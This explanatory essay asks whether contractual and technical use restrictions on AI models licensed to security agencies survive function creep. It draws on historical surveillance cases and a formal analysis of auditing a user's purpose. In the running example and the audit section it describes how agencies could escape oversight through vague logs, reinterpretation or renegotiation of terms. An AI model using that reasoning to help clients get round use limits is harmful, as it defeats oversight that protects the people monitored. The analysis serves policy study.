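# Can use restrictions on AI models survive function creep inside government clients?

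## What use restrictions and function creep are

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models license them to armies, intelligence services and other security agencies, often on terms that forbid some uses. A use restriction is any rule, in a contract, a law or the technology itself, that bars some uses of a model the client otherwise has the right to run. One common restriction limits surveillance of the client's own population. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms have always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract with a similar limit. Whether such limits hold depends on what clients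 do with the models after delivery. These agencies have broad legal powers, work largely in secret and may find new uses for tools they already have.

### Function creep and its neighbours

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset from its approved purpose to others that nobody openly decided on. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. The system starts doing a different kind of thing without people noticing, usually because each step looks like a small extension of the last. As a result, people who would have had reason to object never get the chance. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a workplace system that controls who may enter company grounds but might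 come to record attendance or check whether workers are wearing face masks.

People often welcome new uses for old systems and call them innovation. For Koops, a new use is creep when nobody sufficiently acknowledges that the change is transformative and needs discussion. This test also separates creep from open expansion by law. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added new purposes for which organisations may reuse personal data, as the law firm RPC explains in *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026). Critics could debate that change while it was still a bill.

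Function creep also differs from misuse by one official. A police officer who looks up a former partner in a database breaks a rule but does not change what the database is used for, so discipline or prosecution is a fitting response. With function creep there may be no culprit, because everyone is following instructions. Misuse can become function creep when supervisors tolerate a shortcut and colleagues copy it, making it the unit's normal practice.

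Kornweitz argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate rather than an exception, because designers build face recognition and similar systems so that others can repurpose them. That seems largely right, and it makes a one-time approval a weak safeguard. Even if new uses are normal, the concept is still needed to distinguish uses that somebody openly decided on from those that nobody did.

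### Purpose limitation and three remedies

The principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law is aimed at this problem. An organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. According to the guidelines in PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, an organisation that plans a new use must check that it is compatible with the original purpose or obtain specific consent, unless the law provides for the new use.

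The principle is weaker in security work than this suggests. Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information* describes how police tend to treat any law-enforcement aim as compliant, without checking whether it fits the original aim. The principle also covers personal data but generally not trained models. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from patients' voices. If the model contains no personal data, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which can then use it on recordings of applicants. The paper proposes requiring anyone who trains, uses or transfers a model to stay within the purposes for which its training data were collected. This rule suits a diagnostic model trained on one dataset. It is harder to apply to a model trained on text from many sources, because that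 text was not collected for a single purpose. The permitted purposes of such a model have to be set in some other way.

A use restriction can be written into a purpose-bound licence, which permits the client to use the model only for listed purposes, or for all purposes except listed ones. Technical purpose binding is engineering that makes a model or dataset work only for approved users, data or tasks. Kornweitz discusses a proposal to make police analytics pause when a query might not fit the approved purpose, until a human clears it, and points out that the pause itself can hurt people, such as those waiting for an agency to issue documents. The remaining remedy is audit, in which a reviewer compares the audit log with what the agency had permission to do. The log records who ran which query, when, and for what stated reason.

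### Who can see what

All three remedies depend on someone being able to see how the model is used, and a model usually passes through several organizations before it reaches its user. The developer trains the model, and a contractor called an integrator builds it into a product and supplies it to the agency, where an analyst types the questions. Cloud companies may also host the model.

Anthropic began supplying Claude Gov, its models for national security users, to the Pentagon through partner platforms in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, on undisputed evidence, that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment. Claude Gov contains a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The court therefore called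 the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

OpenAI chose a different arrangement. Its models stay in the cloud, the company keeps control of its safety stack (the classifiers, monitors and access controls around a hosted model), and OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the client. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It first published that description a day after reaching the deal, before there was any record of use to check it against.

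The rest of the chain follows from who operates the computers. Contracts differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Link in the chain | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that has handed the model over | The contract, and whatever the client reports | Prompts, answers, connected data |
| Developer that hosts the model | Traffic that its classifiers and cleared staff can reach | Where the data came from, and what the agency does with an answer |
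| Integrator | The product, and the data sources it connected | Daily use, unless it also runs the system |
| Agency | Users, queries, data and results, if it keeps an audit log | Whatever it chose not to record |
| Analyst | Their own prompts and the answers | Often the licence terms and the origin of the data |

The party with the best view is the agency, which is also the party that the restriction binds.

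### Why a general-purpose model differs from a camera or a database

Function creep also happens with cameras and databases. But a number-plate camera generally needs new software or a link to another register before it can serve a new purpose, and somebody has to order and pay for that. The order leaves a record that an auditor or journalist may find.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a task-specific model, such as one that scores loan applications, usually has to be rebuilt from scratch for a new task. A general-purpose model can take on a new task through a new prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model. Someone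 else can fine-tune the model without knowing how it was built and without the developer's knowledge. An agency can therefore move from translating letters to profiling their authors with a new instruction and a new file, without a new purchase or a new supplier.

The model may also carry personal information. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that companies train commercial models on personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and that these data have intelligence value once a military adapts the model.

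However, a logged model can leave a better record of intent than a camera does, because a prompt is a written statement of what the user wants. Wang and colleagues also note that the few large developers keep considerable control over the systems they release. That is true when the developer hosts the model, but the court's findings about Claude Gov show that little of that control may remain after a handover.

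### Foreign intelligence, domestic monitoring and the ground between

Domestic monitoring is the tracking or profiling of people inside the client's own country, with or without a warrant. Foreign intelligence concerns foreign states, organisations and people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished between the two in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but refused mass domestic surveillance. Much intelligence material involves both.

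Some function creep happens through incidental collection. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and forbids targeting Americans. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners are still collected, in large volumes according to *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026). A model that sorts this material is doing foreign intelligence on any ordinary reading, but it is also processing Americans' messages.

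US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei warns that AI can combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of a person's whole life. OpenAI's contract now explicitly mentions commercially acquired data, but the clause covers only "deliberate" tracking.

Whether monitoring is domestic depends on where a person is, while American rules often depend on legal status. OpenAI's clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which includes an American living in Berlin, although monitoring someone there isn't domestic. The clause may not protect a foreign student at a march in Chicago, even though the agency would be monitoring that student domestically.

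Commentators also dispute which activities count as mass surveillance. Benjamin Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a commentary on Anthropic's position, notes that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law. He would limit the ban to the covert acquisition of bulk data and allow the analysis of lawfully obtained data. Otherwise, he argues, the ban could cover disease statistics, or a map of where Americans live near a planned bombing target. These examples are fair, but a language model in an intelligence agency mostly analyzes data that others have collected, and Amodei's warning is about that analysis. Wittes's version would be clearer but would not cover much of the danger.

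### A running example and five routes

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a foreign-intelligence unit for sorting foreign-language documents, and the licence bars domestic monitoring. Two years later, the government is using it to profile protesters at home, identifying who organises, who attends and who knows whom.

The starting point has a real counterpart in the contractual exceptions that Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. For the end point, Allison-Hope and Levine write in an opinion article that federal agents in Minnesota used AI and other digital tools to track protesters as well as undocumented migrants. They do not connect those tools to any foreign-intelligence licence. The path from the starting point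 to the end point is hypothetical and could take any of five routes.

1. A new task in the same unit. The unit already reads foreign accounts that post about protests in the country. An analyst asks the model which local organisers share those posts, and then asks for a profile of each organiser. Only the prompts have changed.
2. Transfer to another agency. The unit gives logins to the domestic police, or runs searches for them as a favour. OpenAI's terms address a version of this: Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.
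3. New data. The task is still to sort documents and extract names, but an engineer has connected a feed of domestic social media posts or purchased phone locations.
4. Reinterpretation of the terms. The agency's lawyers conclude that protesters who may be under foreign influence are a foreign-intelligence subject. The wording of the licence stays as it was.
5. Renegotiation of the terms. The client asks for permission for any lawful use, a standard under which the government may do whatever the law allows with the model regardless of the developer's own policy, and the developer agrees.

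These routes can combine, as when an engineer connects the data first and a lawyer finds the justification afterwards. New tasks, new users and new data can show up in an audit log. Reinterpretation is harder to catch, because an auditor who accepts the agency's reading will see every query as compliant. Renegotiation looks more like open expansion, since both parties knowingly agree to it. But if the contract is secret, the protesters and the legislature know no more than they would have under the other four routes.

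### Four conditions for survival

A use restriction survives only if the prohibited use is clearly defined and can be detected, and someone is both able and willing to stop it.

Whether a restriction covers a particular use depends on small differences in wording. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI's general usage policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow monitoring that the law permits. Anthropic's public policy restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. If an agency authorised its own profiling of protesters, Anthropic's wording would cover it, but OpenAI's might not.

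A well-drafted licence can meet that condition, and it gives the developer a right to object. Audit can reveal the barred use. Technical binding can stop it, and so can a developer that hosts the model, by cutting off access. But whether anyone is willing to enforce the restriction depends on incentives, which licences, audits and technical binding don't provide. The agency wants the profiles, and the developer wants to keep the client. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, for example, was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but that it does not expect this to happen.

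## Surveillance systems that spread beyond their stated purpose, and some that did not

Governments were putting limits on surveillance systems long before they licensed language models, and some of those limits are old enough to judge. The best-documented ones came from statutes, court cases and ministers' promises and covered cameras and databases, so they are only indirect evidence about a developer's licence. But they show how agencies come to use a system beyond its approved purpose, and who notices.

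### Delhi's search for missing children

In March 2018 the Delhi police acquired face-recognition software from Innefu Labs to identify missing children, according to The Federal's *Amit Shah says Delhi cops used facial recognition to pin rioters*. Deccan Herald reported that two Delhi High Court judges had asked the police to try such a program for two weeks, because the central government could not say when its own would be ready. India TV's *Delhi HC expresses disappointment as police fails to trace missing children* reported that the court later called it "unacceptable" that the program had not helped to solve a single missing-child case. More than 5,000 children who had disappeared over three years were still missing.

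On 22 December 2019 the police extended the use of their face recognition software to a political rally for the first time, during a speech by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They also began feeding it footage of protests against a new citizenship law, to pick out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements". The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019) attributes these details to The Indian Express, which uncovered the practice. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, The Indian Express also found that the police were comparing faces with three sets of photographs: one of more than 150,000 people with police records, one of 2,000 terrorism suspects, and one of "rabble-rousers and miscreants". The police had compiled the last set from protest footage, so someone who went to one demonstration could turn up as a match at the next.

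The same force kept using the software to compare faces, but with new footage and photographs. In January 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, asked the police for their legal basis. The police cited *Sadhan Haldar*, a case brought by the father of a missing 13-year-old girl, but gave the software's purpose as police investigation. The foundation published the reply in Panoptic's *Delhi Police*. The case gives little support for that purpose. The Delhi High Court's *Sadhan Haldar versus The State NCT of Delhi* (2018) describes the search for the girl, including a reward and a polygraph test, without mentioning face recognition. Even taking the two-week trial into account, the court was interested only in finding children.

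The new use kept growing. In March 2020 the home minister told parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,900 people involved in riots in Delhi, using photographs from driving licences and voter cards, according to Biometric Update's *Minister says more than 1,900 Delhi rioters identified by facial biometrics*. The police issued rules later, in a June 2022 order that allowed face recognition for "suspected individuals or known criminals". According to The News Minute, the government now cites that order as the system's authority, which means the police in effect authorised their own use of it.

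Delhi Police told India's Supreme Court in August 2026 that their facial recognition system had picked out 2,873 people with criminal records in one week of July at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. The police said the system does not build profiles of peaceful protesters who have no record. Even if that is true, a camera has to scan the whole crowd to find the people on a list. The list also includes people whom the police have accused but no court has convicted. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a member of parliament's challenge, which seeks to halt this surveillance until Parliament passes a law on it, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

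### Border photographs on American streets

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travellers' faces against stored photographs through its Traveler Verification Service. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from inside the country, began using the same service on the street. An ICE agent photographs someone with a phone, and an app called Mobile Fortify sends the picture to CBP's service. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and check them against another database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises the February 2025 government privacy form that describes these steps. The form also covers "associates" of the person the agents stopped.

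Some of the photographs in the database behind the DHS face-scanning app come from trusted-traveller programmes, which people join to get through airports faster, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an advisory from an immigrants' rights group. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) reports that the database holds more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents pull up images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Officials had confirmed more than 100,000 uses of the app by January 2026, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026).

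CBP and ICE both belong to the Department of Homeland Security, so the photographs never had to leave the department, but there were changes in who could search them and where. In October 2025 CBP released a similar app for local police who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial-recognition mobile app for state/local law enforcement*. By June 2026 ICE was planning an app for local officers that would search more than 250 million records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

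The public learned of Mobile Fortify from emails leaked to the news site 404 Media. Officials had recorded the new use in the privacy form, but the form became public only later, through a freedom of information request. Illinois and Chicago have sued the department over the app, and members of Congress have demanded that ICE stop using it.

### Video analysis in France

BriefCam is an Israeli program that searches video footage automatically and has an optional face-recognition function. French police may use such software on recorded footage in criminal investigations if they follow the code of criminal procedure and declare the software to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose alleged that the national police had been using BriefCam illegally and in secret since 2015, and that officers were using the face-recognition function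 without a judge's involvement. The official inspection report *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024) sets out these allegations.

The CNIL's inspectors demanded documents in December 2023. They also visited a Paris police department and the criminal intelligence unit of the gendarmerie, France's military police, according to the CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024). Their findings were milder than the allegations in one important respect, as neither the police nor the gendarmerie was analysing live camera images, according to a public statement by the CNIL (2024). But the interior ministry had not filed its compliance paperwork on time, and the CNIL gave it formal notice to comply with the rules. Six French communes also received notices. The ministry promised to comply, according to Biometric Update's *Discrepancy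 in enforcement between biometric data protection in public, private sectors*.

The regulator learns from the declaration that a system exists and what it is for. Without one, it investigated only after journalists had published. BriefCam also resembles a general-purpose model in that the sensitive function was already in the product, so the police could start recognising faces without buying anything more.

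In 2023, France passed a law for the Paris Olympics that let the authorities use software to analyse live camera images at sporting, recreational and cultural events. The experiment was to end in March 2025. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, left it in place in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023). The Sénat, the upper house, later judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it.

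Despite that finding, legislators added an extension of the experiment to a bill on transport security. The constitutional court removed it in April 2025 because it had no connection with the rest of the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the court. The ruling was about procedure, so legislators could try again, and they did in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. In December 2025 the National Assembly rejected *Amendement n° 249* (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025), which would have deleted the article containing the extension.

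The new date falls about two years before the Games the bill was for. A supporter in the Assemblée nationale committee defended the date, saying that an experiment should not go on forever and that the Paris trial had started too late to test the software properly. Opponents replied in an Assemblée amendment that the government was preparing to make the system permanent. Another Assemblée amendment, to a later bill, proposed moving the end date to 2030 and widening the permitted uses.

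By Koops's test, this is open expansion rather than function creep, because legislators debated and voted on each step. The end date forced those debates, but it could not ensure that the experiment ended, because the legislature that set the date could also move it.

### Singapore's contact-tracing promise

TraceTogether was Singapore's system for finding people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In June 2020 the minister Vivian Balakrishnan promised that its data would be used "purely for contact tracing. Period.", according to Vulcan Post (2021). MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* reported that more than 70 per cent of the population was using it by late December. Two weeks later a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021) answered for the government, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether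 TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation.

In this case nobody had changed the system, the data or the law. The police had this power before the app existed, and a minister's promise could not remove it. Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the code. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in the government had corrected him for months.

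Within days, Singapore's government admitted its error and announced a law to restrict police use of the data to seven kinds of serious offence (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). The police seem to have used the data very little. Shanmugam told parliament in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that they had asked for it once, in a murder case. The new limit was looser than the original promise, but unlike the promise, it bound the police.

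In this episode, a contract that allowed any lawful use would have permitted police access from the first day, whatever the public believed, because an old and very general power already made that access lawful.

### German truck tolls and American census records

Germany's truck-toll system records lorries' journeys across the motorway network, information that is useful to detectives. The toll statute strictly prohibited any use other than tolling, and parliament passed it only on that condition, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. The group was responding to an interior minister who had announced a bill to lift the ban.

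There was pressure behind that plan. In one murder case, investigators suspected that the killer might be a truck driver, and people asked why the police could not consult the toll data. Humanistische Union replied in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* that such a search would go through the records of hundreds or thousands of uninvolved drivers and companies. The minister's plan did not become law.

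The data have since acquired some new uses. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag covered the use of toll records for statistics and as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls. The toll operator, Toll Collect, and a federal agency, BALM, now publish traffic reports from the data twice a year, such as *Mautnetz und Lkw-Verkehr*. An amendment published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), in December 2025 covered matters such as emission classes. The stated aims of these changes do not include police access, and the ban appears to be still in force, although its current wording would be stronger evidence of that than a bill's stated aims.

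American census records also had a statutory limit, but it failed in wartime. Individual answers were confidential by law until the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the Census Bureau share data with other agencies "for use in connection with the conduct of war". The Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to research by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported in the Los Angeles Times (2007). In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, and the Bureau supplied names and addresses, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The request came from an investigation into threats against President Roosevelt, which centred on a man who was already in a mental hospital.

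The Bureau broke no law, because the act permitted the disclosure. Congress's exception expired in 1947, and the law again forbids the Bureau to release data that could identify a person. According to Fordham University, it emerged in 2004 that the Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on people of Arab ancestry by postal code. The protection still has a gap, because an agency can use a table like that to choose which neighbourhoods to look at, even though it names no one.

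### What the surviving limits had

The seven histories differ most in where the limit came from and in how long the public took to find out.

| System | Where the limit came from | How the use spread, or why it did not | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi face recognition | The reason for buying it | Police added protest footage | A newspaper, about a week after the first rally |
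| Mobile Fortify | The border setting of the original checks | ICE agents and then local police gained access | A news site with leaked emails, within months |
| BriefCam | Criminal procedure and a duty to declare | Police did not declare it | An investigative outlet, after about eight years by its own account |
| French live video analysis | A statute with an end date | Legislators moved the date | Parliament, as it happened |
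| TraceTogether | A minister's promise | An older police power applied all along | A minister, seven months after the promise |
| German toll data | A statutory ban on other uses | The attempt to lift the ban failed | The interior minister announced the plan |
| US census records | A statutory duty of confidentiality | A wartime act suspended it until 1947 | Two researchers, almost 64 years later |

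The German limit is written as a ban on other uses. In Delhi, the only stated purpose was a reason for buying the software, which did not forbid other uses. Singapore's promise did rule out other uses, but a statute took precedence over it. The German ban was itself a statute, so a minister who wanted to change it had to announce a bill, which opponents could respond to the same day, and then win a vote. German constitutional law also helped, because it generally lets the state use data only for the purpose it collected them for, as a Bundestag research paper explains.

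Who holds the data also matters. A separate company, now state-owned, runs the German toll system under a transport agency's supervision, so the police have to ask an outsider for data, whereas ICE only had to ask another part of its own department. This separation works only if the outsider is willing to refuse, and the Census Bureau, though separate from the Secret Service, lobbied for the power to share its data.

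After the war, the Bureau had a strong reason of its own to protect the records, because it cannot count people who are afraid to answer. Singapore's government had a similar reason to keep its promise while TraceTogether was voluntary. A foreign-intelligence unit that uses a language model does not need the people it studies to cooperate, so it has no comparable reason to hold back.

A developer's licence has only some of the German ban's strengths. It can clearly forbid other uses, and the developer is an outsider that may refuse to change the terms. But the two parties can amend a licence in private, whereas the German interior minister needed a public vote to change the ban. The developer can also complain only about uses it learns of. In the German case, the police could not use the data unless somebody handed them over, so there was much less to detect.

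These histories offer little evidence on whether technical limits can hold a system to its stated purpose, because hardly anyone tried them. Delhi's software could not check whether a face belonged to a missing child. An engineer could have prevented the dispute over BriefCam by removing face recognition from the French police's copies. Removing a function from a language model is harder, because the model uses much the same abilities to translate a letter as to profile its writer.

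No public account credits an agency's own audit with discovering any of the spread. It came to light through journalists, researchers and a parliamentary question. French inspectors established what the police were and weren't doing with BriefCam, but only after journalists had told them where to look. An audit that starts only after a scandal can still correct exaggerated claims, as this one did, but it will not catch function creep early.

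### Limits that never make the news

These cases can't show whether most limits fail, because researchers and journalists choose cases where something happened. Nobody has a reason to write about a police force that buys software for one purpose and uses it only for that purpose for ten years. The German ban is well known largely because a minister tried to remove it.

Some invented numbers show how much selective news coverage can distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose that 100 systems have use restrictions and 20 of them spread beyond their purpose. Journalists report on 10 of those, and on two of the 80 whose limits hold, because somebody attacks those limits. A reader then knows of 12 cases, 10 of them failures, so the failure rate looks like 83 per cent when it is really 20 per cent.

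Secrecy, by contrast, makes failures look rarer than they are. If 70 of the 100 systems had spread and journalists had discovered only five, the reader would know of only five failures. Published cases cannot show how often restrictions fail, because limits that hold and failures that stay secret both go unreported.

These seven cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible and how it happened. They also allow a rough comparison of limits that came under similar pressure, which is why the toll data are more informative than a system that no police force ever wanted. But the cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and all five countries they come from have newspapers and courts that sometimes expose function creep.

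A better study would list restricted systems when they are approved and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones. The French Olympic law came close to this for one system, because it had a defined purpose, an end date and an official evaluation.

### No documented case yet for language models

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an agency licensing a language model for a narrow security task and then using it for domestic monitoring. The protest surveillance in Minnesota that Allison-Hope and Levine describe has no known connection to such a licence. Mobile Fortify has similar effects, but it matches faces and fingerprints and is not a language model.

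One possible explanation for the lack of reported cases is that function creep hasn't happened with these models. Agencies have used them for only a few years, and some of the licences forbid it. But even if it had happened, it would probably have gone unreported. Protesters in Delhi could see the police filming them, and a person whom an ICE agent stops can see the phone. People outside the agency don't see the prompts given to a model, and even the developer may not, as the court found in the case of Claude Gov.

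Official lists of AI systems are of limited help. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the requirement exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, where such a licence would most likely be. Inventories also record a system's declared purpose, so an entry for sorting foreign documents would look the same after analysts started using the system to profile protesters.

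The census case shows the risk of reading too much into a clean record. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* includes the verdict that there was "no evidence" that identifiable records had ever left the Bureau under the wartime act. Decades later, Seltzer and Anderson found the evidence in government files, where it had been all along.

The silence is stronger evidence that no such case exists if a real one would probably have come out by now. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that such a case exists, and a real case would have had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 17 per cent. If a real case would have had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. For a model on a classified network, a 10 per cent chance of disclosure seems closer to the truth.

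## What formal analysis shows about enforcing a purpose

Even a complete audit log would show an outside reviewer only what analysts did with a model, and the reviewer would still have to work out why they did it. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) formulates that problem mathematically. The paper is about hospitals and medical records, but its result applies to anyone who is allowed to use a tool for only some purposes.

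### When an action is for a purpose

Earlier enforcement systems relied on labels. In some, an administrator assigned a purpose to each job role and each file, and users could open a file if its purpose matched their role's. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, pointed out that nobody had explained how to choose the labels, and that a person in the right role could still use a file for the wrong purpose.

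Under their own definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a doctor who orders a test to treat a patient has ordered it for treatment even if it finds nothing. There may also be other ways to reach the same goal. But the action can't be redundant, so the plan would have to serve the purpose less well without it.

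Tschantz and colleagues tested whether people use the word "purpose" this way by surveying 187 people about a hospital that may share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker planned to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95 per cent thought the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned to save the hospital money and the patient happened to recover, 71 per cent thought the case worker had broken it. By that standard, an agency that profiles protesters and happens to find a foreign agent has not been doing foreign intelligence. However, the respondents knew what the case worker was planning, and an auditor has to infer it.

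The formal version represents plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical description of someone who makes choices under uncertainty. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function *t*, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state;
- a reward function *r*, which scores how well an action in a given state serves the purpose;
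- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and then acting as well as possible, is

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V\*(s′)

Here V\*(s′) is the highest value the person can get from the next state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. Under an optimal plan, the person always takes an action with the highest Q\*. Each purpose has its own reward function, so in the same hospital the best plan for treating patients can differ from the best plan for making money.

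### The audit algorithm

In the paper's main example, a doctor takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends it to the doctor's own private practice for a special test. The hospital allows this only for treatment. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis nine times out of ten. When it isn't, the practice's test produces a diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and a second opinion adds none.

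An auditor who has built this MDP, with treatment as the purpose, runs the algorithm on the doctor's log:

1. The algorithm checks that the logged sequence could happen in the MDP at all. An impossible sequence counts as a violation.
2. It solves the MDP, which gives the best obtainable value V\* for every state.
3. It compares the Q\* of each logged action with the V\* of the state in which the doctor took it. If Q\* is lower, someone planning only for treatment would have done something else, so the log shows a violation.
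4. It looks for redundant actions. If an action has a Q\* of zero or less, the doctor could have stopped instead and lost nothing, which again counts as a violation.
5. If every action passes, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it to the practice anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, diagnosing at once is worth 12 points, while sending the X-ray first is worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. No optimal treatment plan includes that step, so the log proves a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was best for the patient. The doctor may still have sent it only for the fee, but nobody can tell that from the log. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

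In general, the auditor compares the set of behaviours that could have produced the log with the set that fits an optimal plan for the permitted purpose. The auditor can prove a violation from the log only if the two sets don't overlap. A vague log makes the first set larger, so an agency that records less is harder to catch, even if everything it records is true.

The paper argues that proving compliance is practically impossible because another purpose could nearly always explain the same actions. It treats this as a small loss, since a person who passes the audit is at least doing "the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is fair for the doctor, whose patient gets a useful test, but less reassuring for an intelligence agency, where the harm may come from what somebody does with the model's answer after the log ends.

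### One prompt, two purposes

In the running example, the licence allows a foreign-intelligence unit to sort foreign-language documents but bars domestic monitoring. An analyst pastes in a foreign-language thread about a coming protest and asks the model to summarise it and list the people involved. This prompt is an equally sensible first step for finding out whether a foreign state is behind the thread and for finding the local organisers, so a reviewer can't tell from the log which purpose the analyst had.

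Next, the analyst asks for a profile of one local organiser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report on the foreign accounts is worth 10 points to foreign intelligence. Making the profile first delays the report by one step, but with probability *p* it exposes a foreign agent, which is worth another 20 points. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, reporting at once is worth 10 and profiling first is worth 0.9 × (10 + 20*p*). The best plan includes the profile only if *p* is at least about 5.6 per cent.

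An auditor who puts *p* at 1 per cent gets a value of 9.18 for the profile and can prove a violation from the log. If the agency's lawyers put *p* at 10 per cent, the value is 10.8 and the profile counts as proper foreign intelligence. The algorithm would then flag an analyst who skipped the profile, because skipping it is no longer optimal. The verdict therefore depends on who chooses the numbers, and when the agency's lawyers reinterpret the licence, they are in effect raising *p*. The agency also knows much more than an outsider about how often organisers turn out to be foreign agents.

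The algorithm would also flag honest analysts who work clumsily, because people rarely plan optimally. Another difficulty is that people pursue several purposes at once. The 2011 report gives the example of a traveller from Philadelphia who could drive to a business meeting in New York or to a lecture in Washington, but has to fly to manage both. An auditor might test whether the traveller would still have taken each flight without the lecture. The traveller would then have driven to New York, so the test implies that even the New York flight was partly for the lecture, which seems wrong. A joint project between a foreign-intelligence unit and the domestic police would raise the same problem.

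Audits also take much longer as the number of states grows. On a small laptop, auditing an MDP with 1,088 states took between 1.3 and 27 seconds, and auditing one with 16,250 states took up to 70 minutes. Computers are faster now, but an analyst's conversation with a language model has vastly more than 16,250 possible states. Tschantz, Datta and Wing later switched to a kind of MDP in which the planner can't fully observe the current state, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, still found the available proposals unsatisfactory, because they left the meaning of purpose ambiguous or gave too little support for enforcing policies while a system runs.

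### Lists, bans and separate duties

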